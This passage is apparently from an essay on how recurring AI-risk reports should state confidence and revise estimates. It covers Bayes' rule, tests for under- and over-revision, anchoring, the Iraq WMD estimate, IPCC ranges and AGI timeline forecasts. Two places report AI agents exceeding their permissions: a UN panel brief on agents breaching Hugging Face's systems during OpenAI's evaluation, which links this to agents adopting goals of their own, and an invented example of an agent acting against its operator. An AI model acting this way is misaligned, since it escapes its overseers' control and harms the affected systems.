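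A developer can also be more confident if it claims less. "The system poses no cyber risk" is very hard to support, while "The chance of losses above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage" is easier. The same trade-off applies to Helgeson, Bradley and Hill's ranges. In a series of reports, this becomes a problem if a developer keeps "high confidence" from one edition to the next while weakening the claim without saying so.

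The team had language models play a panel of experts to estimate figures for the individual components. This makes the estimates reproducible, but models can consistently repeat the same mistake. The team found it hard to put numbers on confidence, though it says that working them out can improve the safety case. It also recommends bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. A recurring report could do this with little effort by asking one outside reader per edition to identify the weakest step in each main argument, and printing the answer.

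### Dissent and bargaining

ODNI requires analysts to tell readers about significant differences between agencies. The COVID-19 summary did this well. It gave the number of agencies on each side and their grades, and explained that the agencies differed mostly in how they weighed intelligence reports and scientific publications.

The 2002 estimate on Iraq also included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which found the evidence inadequate to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The bureau was right, but its dissent did not stop the war. Readers may ignore a printed dissent, but people can later check which analysts had doubts and why. Without that record, a later edition might present the correction as something nobody could have known.

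It matters who writes the dissent. Before the UN created its AI panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a committee of experts draft the annual report and that a separate advisory council add footnotes of dissent. The council could also change the wording if two-thirds of its members agreed. The aim was to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The footnotes seem harmless as long as they are labeled as the council's. The voting rule is riskier, because the council could remove a finding that every expert on the committee supported, and readers of the published text couldn't tell.

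IPCC plenaries show how such negotiations can go. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* recounts that at the plenary of July and August 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement that humans have warmed the climate. India said that confidence differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the scientists' working group, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact. The delegates compromised by replacing "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land".

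Germany's delegate, by contrast, asked why the authors called it only "virtually certain" that land will keep warming more than the ocean surface, rather than stating it as a fact. The authors answered that natural variability can mask the warming for a while.

Neither exchange did much harm to the science, and the text on the atmosphere, ocean and land is arguably more precise than the original. It is probably more harmful that some authors, knowing delegates will challenge them, decide in advance to keep contentious findings out of the summary. One author described having to state a confidence level for the summary as a "reality check", which may be healthy. But if authors drop a finding because a delegation will fight it, readers will never know there was anything to disagree about. Writers who expect such pressure should set their grades before the negotiation starts and publish any changes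 that result.

### How the UN panel states its agreement

The UN panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the General Assembly told them to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. In their July 2026 report, the members describe the contents as a "broad consensus". They don't expect any member to endorse every point, and they affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

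Readers can learn very little about any particular finding from this disclaimer. Suppose the report makes 100 claims and each of 40 members rejects five, for a total of 200 rejections. If the rejections are spread evenly, two members reject each claim, and "broad consensus" is a fair description. But the total is the same if 20 members reject each of ten claims and nobody rejects the other 90. The disclaimer fits both cases, so a government relying on one of the ten disputed claims would have no warning.

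The panel also doesn't grade its findings with confidence levels or a likelihood scale. The closest it comes is listing the topics on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, which in effect sorts its findings into two classes.

Two classes are too few to describe the evidence on jobs. The panel cites a study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. In one chapter, it treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. In its list of gaps, it says that current research supports no clear conclusion about the shape of labor-market effects. Both statements can be true, but the institutional explanation is weak support for policy because differences in workers and methods may also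 explain the contrast. A note such as "limited evidence, low agreement" beside the explanation would have made that weakness obvious.

The panel does much better on economic growth, where it gives the range of forecasts. Cautious estimates have AI adding less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, the output that labor and capital don't account for. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold. The panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, who disagreed mostly about how the economy would respond to a given pace of AI progress, and much less about the pace itself. The next edition's writers can use that finding to decide where to look for evidence. But the main text describes the survey's median of 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity, while a footnote describes it as productivity growth. If the footnote is right,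 AI's contribution must be less than 1.2% a year, unless productivity would stay flat or fall without AI.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticized the panel a week after the report came out for smoothing over disagreement. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and use calibrated language for the strength of the evidence. They also say it is unclear whether governments filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. The panel had already written that it exercised full discretion over the content, though it didn't describe the procedure. The other criticisms hold, but the panel had three months between its first meeting and publication, and agreeing on evidence grades for dozens of findings across seven fields would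 have taken much of that time.

Its first thematic brief, published in September, is more careful in one respect. The brief concerns AI agents that, while OpenAI was evaluating them, breached the systems of the company Hugging Face. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it doesn't treat its uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. The panel also draws two lessons from the incident. The "default" lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The press release doesn't report how sure the panel is of this second lesson, or whether all 40 members accept it.

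The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel may not be able to negotiate a full system of grades by then. But it has only 40 members, so it could vote on each main finding and print the number who disagree, with a sentence from them explaining why.

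## Working out how far a judgment should move

In January 2027 the invented report's writers put the chance of their main event at 10%. By April, three of the 24 months have passed without it. Then a national regulator rules in writing that an AI agent cost a company US$2 million by acting against its operator's instructions. The loss is far below the US$100 million threshold, so the main event still hasn't happened. But the writers said in their last edition that they would raise their estimate by at least 5 percentage points after a first finding of this kind, and now they have to decide on a figure.

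### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the judgment is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if it is false. Odds are converted back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds.

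Three months without the US$100 million finding are evidence against any government making it by the end of 2028. If no government will make it by then, the first three months are certain to pass without it. If one will, and every month is equally likely, the chance of that is about 87%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.87, which lowers the odds of a finding from 0.111 to 0.097, a probability of 8.8%. The formula for a constant risk, 1 − 0.9^(21/24), gives the same answer.

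The writers estimate a 30% probability that this regulator would have ruled against this agent if a US$100 million finding were coming before the deadline, and a 10% probability if no such finding were coming. The ratio is 3, so the odds triple to 0.29 and the estimate rises to about 22%.

Both answers are guesses. A ratio of 2 would have given 16%, and a ratio of 5, 33%. But asking both questions protects the writers from the common mistake of asking only whether the news fits the danger. If they had thought a ruling against the agent was 30% likely either way, the ratio would have been 1 and the estimate would have stayed at 8.8%, however alarming the headlines.

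The same ratio moves some estimates much more than others. A ratio of 3 raises 50% to 75%, but 1% only to 2.9%. If the ruling had the same ratio for the writers' other judgment, about an incident with more than 10,000 deaths, the risk would triple from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, a rise of only 0.02 percentage points.

### Counting an incident once

Suppose that in June a parliamentary committee holds hearings on the same US$2 million loss. If the writers multiply by 3 again for the July edition, their estimate rises to about 46%. That is too large an increase, because the committee would probably have held hearings after such a ruling whether or not a much larger loss was coming. For someone who already knows about the ruling, the hearings add almost no evidence unless a witness reveals something new.

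A dated list of evidence prevents most of these mistakes:

| Date | Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Starting estimate | | 10% |
| April 2027 | Three months without the event | 0.87 | 8.8% |
| April 2027 | Regulator's ruling on a US$2 million loss | 3 | 22% |
| July 2027 | Three more months without the event | 0.84 | 20% |
| July 2027 | Hearings on the same loss | 1 | 20% |

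Overlap is harder to spot when the evidence comes from different organizations. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and many people moved their forecasts of advanced AI earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asked why they had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace. Anyone who had already taken full account of the companies' statements should have changed their forecast less in November. But developers have reasons to exaggerate, so confirmation from outsiders did add some evidence.

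### Revisions that writers can foresee

Before the regulator ruled, the writers could have worked out how their estimate would change in either case. Their answers to the two questions implied about a 12% chance of a ruling against the agent, which would raise their estimate to 22%. In the other 88% of cases, it would fall to 7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 8.8%, the same as their original estimate.

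This always holds for consistent estimates. If *E* is some piece of evidence that may or may not arrive, then

estimate now = P(*E*) × estimate after *E* + P(not *E*) × estimate without *E*

because the right-hand side is the same probability split into two cases. Today's estimate should therefore equal the expected value of tomorrow's. A team that prints 10% while privately expecting to be at about 20% in the next edition should print 20% now.

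The rule is about the average change, and the most likely change can still be predictable. In the example, the writers would most likely have lowered their probability a little, with a small chance of raising it a lot. Most judgments about rare harms by a fixed date behave this way, so a long run of small declines is not a sign of bad judgment. The rule also does not apply to rolling horizons, because each edition then covers a different period. Writers may reasonably put the chance of an attack in the next 24 months at 10% and expect to give 15% a year later, when the next 24 months will include more capable AI.

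Writers can check themselves by writing down estimates for hypothetical results before the real ones arrive. In a similar exercise, a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much they would expect AI progress to accelerate, and with what effects on society, given several hypothetical results. If a team's answers to such questions don't average out to its current estimate, it has to change either the answers or the estimate.

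### Nordhaus's test

Outsiders can test whether writers follow this rule. If three successive estimates are *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the revisions between them are *r*₁ = *p*₁ − *p*₀ and *r*₂ = *p*₂ − *p*₁. When the writers publish *p*₁, they already know *r*₁. Whatever it was, they should expect *r*₂ to be zero on average, because *p*₁ should already include any change they expect. The product *r*₁ × *r*₂ must then also average zero, which means that successive revisions are uncorrelated.

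Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran tests of this kind on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of the 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so one upward revision tended to follow another. The forecasters had apparently added news to their forecasts gradually, a habit with both psychological and institutional causes.

Suppose news justifies raising an estimate from 10% to 22%, but a cautious team closes only half of the remaining gap in each edition. It will print 16%, 19% and 20.5% over the next three editions, and a reader who sees the first step can guess the direction of the next two.

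Suppose a judgment with a distant end date stands at 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30% in five consecutive editions. The revisions are 2, 3, 5 and 10 points, all upward. Multiplying each revision by the next gives 6, 15 and 50, which average about 24. Under-revision produces positive averages like this one, whereas a team that revised correctly would average zero over many series.

But one series proves nothing, because four revisions would all go the same way one time in eight even if up and down were equally likely each time. A team that starts at 10% and revises perfectly can have up to a one in three chance of reaching 30% at some point. If the chance were any higher, the team's later estimates would average more than 10%. Each step in the series needs evidence with a likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 1.7, and four modest pieces of bad news in a row are not unusual.

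A report with forty judgments, each revised four times, has 120 pairs of consecutive revisions to test, far more than a single judgment provides. The pairs aren't all independent, though, because one big story can move a dozen judgments at once. The writers should also keep their unrounded estimates, because rounding to the nearest 5 points hides most small revisions.

### Movement and uncertainty

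A team can also revise an estimate too much, and another test checks for both failures. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) starts from the idea that someone who keeps learning should on average become more certain. A person who changes an estimate a lot but stays unsure is probably reacting to noise, and one who becomes very sure after hardly changing it has probably been too slow to revise.

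The test measures movement as the sum of the squared revisions, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a person who revises correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For one revision, the proof takes a line:

E[(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²] = E[*p*₁²] − *p*₀² = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − E[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]

Here E is the expected value, and both steps work because the expected value of *p*₁ is *p*₀. Adding up the revisions extends the result to a whole series.

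| Readings | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10, 30, 10, 30, 10% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10, 12, 15, 20, 30% | 0.014 | −0.12 |

A team is moving too little if most of its series resemble the top row, and flip-flopping if many resemble the middle row. In the bottom row, movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty, which alone would suggest overreaction, but Nordhaus's test suggested underreaction. Uncertainty has grown because the estimate has moved toward 50%, and it will shrink again only when the question gets closer to an answer. One unfinished series isn't enough to tell which diagnosis is right.

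This test is harder to apply to rare events. If the danger in the invented report stays constant and nothing happens, its half-yearly estimates fall from 10% through 7.6, 5.1 and 2.6% to zero. Movement totals only 0.0025, while uncertainty falls by 0.09, so the writers appear to revise far too little. But if the event does happen, the final jump alone adds between 0.81 and 0.95. Weighted at 90% and 10%, the two outcomes give an average movement of 0.09, equal to the fall in uncertainty. Anyone who tests a report on rare harms therefore needs many judgments, including some about harms that did occur.

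### When people move too far

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in a tightly controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. One would expect this if people have only a rough sense of how strong evidence is and treat most of it as moderately strong.

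People who write reports on AI are more likely to overreact to weak signals than to underreact to strong ones. Suppose five minor incidents each deserve a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Together they should move an estimate from 8.8% to 13%. If the writers give each incident a ratio of 1.5 instead, the estimate rises to 42%. The same writers might then give too little weight to the first government ruling, because it looks like one more incident.

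Another form of overreaction is to give the earlier estimate too little weight, and Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) work out the consequences in *Base-Rate Neglect*. Suppose a person at 80% sees mildly supportive evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The odds should go from 4 to 4.8, or 83%. If the person uses only the square root of the old odds, they get 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, or 71%, so supporting evidence has weakened the belief. People who revise this way keep reacting to the latest evidence, and their beliefs never settle. Report writers do the same if they base each edition on the past six months of news alone and ignore their previous estimate.

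### Small steps and long gaps

The best evidence on how good forecasters revise comes from the Good Judgment Project's four-year tournament. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analyzed more than 400,000 of its predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while weaker ones made rare, large revisions or restated their first forecast.

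This is consistent with Nordhaus, whose forecasters seem to have moved in steps that were too small, because a small step is a mistake only when the news behind it justified a large one. A forecaster who moves up 2 points on Monday for one reason and down 1 point on Thursday for another passes Nordhaus's test, but one who takes six weeks to absorb Monday's news fails it, even if the steps are the same size.

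Small steps may also be more a sign of skill than a cause of it. In the tournament, people who revised in small increments owed their advantage to better initial forecasts, which left them less to correct. An experiment within the tournament gives somewhat stronger evidence that small steps help. The researchers report in Scientific American that volunteers randomly assigned to the hour of training were more accurate than the rest and updated more often and in smaller steps, although the materials hadn't explicitly told them to revise that way. But the training could have improved accuracy in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of step size.

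Revisions in a half-yearly report should usually be larger than these. When revisions are uncorrelated, their variances add, so the typical revision grows with the square root of the time between editions. Someone whose estimate typically moves 2 points a week should expect it to move about 10 points in 26 weeks (2 × √26). Writers who publish twice a year and never move more than 2 points are probably missing a lot of news, unless their estimate is already close to 0% or 100%. They can get the benefit of frequent updating by revising a private estimate every week or two and publishing its current value in each edition.

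### Repeated forecasts of advanced AI

Forecasts of when AI will match the best human experts are an obvious place to try these tests, since some people have published theirs many times. However, the available data are only partly adequate for the tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers the same people gave in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than a point, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point.

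That is only one revision per person, and Nordhaus's test needs at least two. The average rise doesn't show that the panel had been slow either, since everyone had seen the same nine months of AI progress. The panel's short-range forecasts give more reason to suspect it was slow. One question concerned METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert expected AI to handle 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

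Todd (2026) gives a panelist's explanation in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new. That was a sensible starting point. If someone gives each trend a 50% chance and then sees evidence each quarter that favors the faster one by 2 to 1, their probability for the faster trend should rise to 67, 80, 89 and then 94%, so four revisions in the same direction can all be correct.

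The AI Futures Project has the longest public record. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row adds the shift of about a year and a half in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

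| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
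| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Leaving out repeats, Kokotajlo made nine revisions, and in six of the eight consecutive pairs both revisions went in the same direction. For Lifland it was five of seven pairs, ignoring the last half-year of 2035 as rounding. This is some evidence that they revised too little each time. But if the direction of each revision were a coin toss, at least six of eight pairs would match about one time in seven. The two men also work together, so Lifland's series isn't independent confirmation, and Kokotajlo's earliest medians are rough conversions from answers to a different question.

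A more basic problem with using medians is that a forecaster can expect their median date to move, whereas they should expect no average change in their probability for a fixed date. If AGI had the same chance of arriving in any year that began without it, each year without it would push the median a year later, even if no one had made an error. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026, and the passing of time can explain perhaps a year of that.

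Evidence explains some of the rest, including evidence that something hadn't happened. Greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps enough for AI to complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there was no such jump. Greenblatt counted its absence as a reason for later dates, just as the invented report's writers counted three quiet months. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt that month.

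The reversal in April 2026 is a good sign by Nordhaus's standard, because someone who extrapolated the 2025 revisions would have expected another delay. Early in 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, published an explanation of why timelines kept getting longer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) admits that the timing was terrible, because the evidence had changed direction just as his research for the explanation was ending.

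In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier but that they felt somewhat more confident, partly because three ways of extrapolating progress gave similar answers. Becoming more certain after little movement is fine once, but Augenblick and Rabin's test flags it if it happens repeatedly. The update also made the group's new dates harder to compare with its old ones. The group had never been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and it decided to assume no such slowdown from then on, which alone could make a date earlier.

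Less than three months later, the group made a much larger change to its forecasts. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now every member of the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

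One of the team's methods is Bayes' rule carried out by simulation. They ran their model many times, kept only the runs that matched the new estimate, and looked at what happened next. The median date for the automated researcher was February 2027. When they also required the runs to show a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because AI's effect was then growing more slowly than in most of the runs they had kept.

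The weakness of this method is that it relies on a model that gave a low probability to what then happened. Suppose the team had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was seriously wrong, and a 30% chance of a speedup this large if it was. Seeing the speedup should raise the chance that the model is wrong to about 45%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They also used several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so their overall forecast doesn't depend on the filtered runs alone.

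In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people moved their judgments too far. Much of the argument is about likelihood ratios. Anthropic might have progressed faster because it gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, and doubling the growth in that computing power could by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. If so, METR's result was fairly probable even without a large contribution from AI, and its likelihood ratio should be smaller. Tadepalli adds that the study covered only the automation of AI research, so it can't show whether automated researchers would soon produce AI that beats experts in every other field. Lifland's team gave that broader milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028.

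Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates the judgments, treating the study as strong evidence that AI research will soon be automated and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Mowshowitz thinks many people were making revisions they should have made months earlier, and that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. The same person could make both mistakes by waiting too long to revise a judgment and then moving it too far.

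The published medians can't show who is right. Augenblick and Rabin's test needs the probability of the same event by the same date in every update, such as the chance of AGI by the end of 2030. A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked the AI Futures Project for a plot of how its whole distribution had changed, or at least a list of values. Medians also don't show changes in how spread out the possible dates are. When asked whether a year of new data should reduce its uncertainty, the group replied that its uncertainty should fall on average, "but also it could easily go up", particularly if progress slowed and the plausible dates spread over more years.

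## Preventing anchoring on the previous edition

The invented report's writers will probably start their January 2028 edition by editing the July 2027 file, so their old estimate of 20% will be one of the first things they see. Anchoring means staying too close to an earlier figure when forming a new one, and it could produce the string of same-direction revisions that Nordhaus's test detects.

### A wheel of fortune and a house in Tucson

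In a 1974 article, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of volunteers. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman later proposed an index for the size of such effects:

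anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, that gives (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. The score would be 0 if people ignored the anchor and 1 if their estimates moved one for one with it. The wheel's number carried no information about the United Nations, so the right score was 0.

Expertise offers limited protection against anchoring. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave real estate agents in Tucson information packs with different listing prices for the same house, then had them tour and appraise it. The highest and lowest listing prices were $18,000 apart, and the agents' average appraisals were about $7,400 apart, giving an anchoring index of 0.41. The index for business students was 0.48. Few of the agents mentioned the listing price when explaining their appraisals.

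ODNI tells analysts to be "alert to influence by existing analytic positions or judgments". The agents probably thought they were alert to this influence, so a warning alone is unlikely to change much.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described a slower form of the problem in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). *ATS 7*, from the newsletter pangearesearch, illustrates it with an analyst who rates a criminal group a "moderate" risk in January. Over the next months, the group changes leaders, the police shift their attention, and the group allies with a logistics network. The analyst compares each development with the January rating, finds it too small to justify a change, and is still reporting "moderate" in June without ever having looked at all the evidence together.

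Suppose ten pieces of news each have a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Any one of them would raise a 10% estimate to 10.9%, which is still 10% when rounded to the nearest 5%. Together they should raise it to 22%. But if writers start from the printed 10% each time, the estimate will never change.

The verbs "continues" and "remains" make it easier to anchor on the previous edition, because an analyst can write "the threat remains elevated" without having checked whether it still is. The Defense Intelligence Agency's style manual warns against overusing both words, according to pangearesearch.

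### When the old figure deserves its weight

Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, the previous edition is based on evidence, so ignoring it would also be a mistake. The right anchoring index for a recurring report is usually well above 0.

How far the new figure should move from the old one depends on how much evidence was behind the old one. In the earlier example, two teams both started at 10%, one with the equivalent of ten incidents behind its figure and the other with a hundred. After the same ten new incidents, the first team should give its old figure half the weight, while the second should give it 91% and move only to 10.9%. If both teams publish 10.9%, the first is anchored on its old figure, but readers can't tell this from the revision alone because the second team correctly made the same one.

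Hindsight also makes sticking with an earlier forecast look worse than it was. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) points out that when the structure of an economy changes, forecasts that were rational at the time can look inefficient afterward. Someone who correctly gave a new trend a one-in-five chance will look stubborn if the trend turns out to be real.

Writers can roughly test for anchoring by trying to defend the figure without mentioning the last edition. If their only reason for 20% is that it was 20% in July, they are anchored. They have good reason to keep the figure if they can name the evidence for it and explain why nothing since then has outweighed that evidence.

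### From one tanker truck to 500 tons

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons shows how old judgments can come to seem more certain when new ones are based on them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) called this problem "layering", which means basing a judgment on earlier ones without carrying over their uncertainty.

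Its clearest example concerns chemical weapons. Analysts judged that the presence of a specific tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002. They then relied largely on this second judgment to conclude that Iraq had restarted production and had stockpiled up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the previous year.

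The estimate did hedge the size of the stockpile, citing "little specific information" and putting it at "probably" at least 100 tons and "possibly" as much as 500. But these hedges applied to the last step, and readers couldn't see the steps before it. If, for illustration, each of the three inferences had a 70% chance of being right when the one before it was, the chain alone would give its conclusion a 34% chance, too low for "probably". The true figure may have been higher, because the analysts had other grounds for suspicion, such as weapons from before 1991 that Iraq had never accounted for. Even so, the estimate's key judgments stated without qualification that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons.

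Most of what the analysts knew about the programs dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. When UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the agencies lost their best source, but their conclusions didn't become more tentative. Analysts interpreted Iraq's use of front companies as a sign of weapons work, although Iraq also used them to buy legitimate goods. They tended to assume that informants who denied the programs existed were lying or ignorant. And they attributed the lack of clear evidence to Iraqi concealment, so finding nothing did not count against their judgment.

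The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) notes a shift between the earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate. Analysts who were only anchoring on the previous edition would have repeated its wording. The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active and growing programs, and found no evidence that political pressure caused the exaggeration. So the assumption stayed fixed while the conclusions built on it grew stronger. This is harder to notice than a figure that never changes, because a reader who sees the wording change between reports will assume the analysts have learned something.

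Writers can prevent most layering by keeping a short record for each judgment. The record should list the earlier judgments it depends on, how likely each now seems, and the date of the newest direct evidence. In the chemical weapons case, anyone who traced the judgment back through such a record would have found that it rested on evidence about a truck.

### A climate range that lasted for decades

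Climate sensitivity is how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 a US committee chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney used a handful of model runs to put it near 3°C, give or take 1.5. The IPCC gave the same range of 1.5–4.5°C in its first three reports and raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007. In 2013 it returned to the 1979 range, even though scientists by then had far better models, satellites and decades of additional warming to study.

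In 1998 van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley argued that the numbers stayed the same partly because their meaning changed, rather than simply through copying. Charney's committee had called its margin of 1.5°C a "probable error", a term that strictly describes a 50% range. In 2013 the IPCC called the same range "likely", meaning at least 66%. Scientists could account for new findings by changing what the range meant rather than its endpoints.

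The stability was also useful. Modelers, economists and diplomats all relied on the range, and each group could understand it in its own way. Van der Sluijs and colleagues argue that this imprecision helped very different groups keep working together. They call the range an "anchoring device", meaning something that holds groups together rather than a bias in anyone's estimate. In *Boundary Objects*, Lahn describes their case as a particularly stable example of a concept that links science and policy.

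Readers can become anchored too. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) warned that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus fixes the expected outcomes in policymakers' minds, while more extreme possibilities are left out or played down. A government that has planned around 3°C for twenty years may barely notice a change at the top of the range.

Later work mostly supported the middle of the old range. In 2020, 25 scientists published a reassessment that had taken about four years. They combined separate lines of evidence from the physics of clouds and other processes, warming since the 1800s, and ancient climates, and arrived at a range of 2.6–3.9°C. The IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5–4°C the next year. Keeping the central figure near 3°C therefore looks justified. The old range's width is more doubtful, since several rounds of ordinary assessment had left it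 unchanged and narrowing it took a deliberate rebuild of the estimate.

### Solar power, underestimated year after year

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. According to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), a piece from Greenpeace's journalism site, the editions from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015, but it added 50 GW.

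The IEA did respond to new data, but only in part. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra that plots successive IEA outlooks against actual installations. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest figures but still projected that installations would stay roughly flat from there, so its figure for any given year kept rising. A report on AI could make the same mistake by adding the newest benchmark scores to every edition while always assuming that progress is about to slow.

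The IEA gave reasons for its caution in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written after its 2018 outlook. Annual solar additions had grown 27% a year over the previous five years, to 97 GW in 2017. At that pace, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, but meeting the policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India would take only about 70 GW a year. Annual additions of onshore wind had already fallen two years running, although wind was getting cheaper. The IEA concluded that without stronger policies the solar market might stagnate or shrink.

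Extending the 27% trend from 2017 gives about 517 GW for 2024. The actual figure was 593 GW, according to a pv magazine column by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, who studied the outlooks of 1993 to 2022. So the growth trend that the IEA had doubted gave, if anything, a slightly low estimate for 2024.

The agency's standing reply is that its outlook "is not, and has never been, a forecast", according to the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020) and its list of frequently asked questions. The main scenario in Hoekstra's graph projected where existing and announced policies would lead. The reply has some merit. China's government set a 2020 solar target of 1.8 GW in 2008 and had raised it to 105 GW by the end of 2016. A scenario that holds policy fixed will be too low whenever governments keep raising their targets, even if the modelers make no mistakes.

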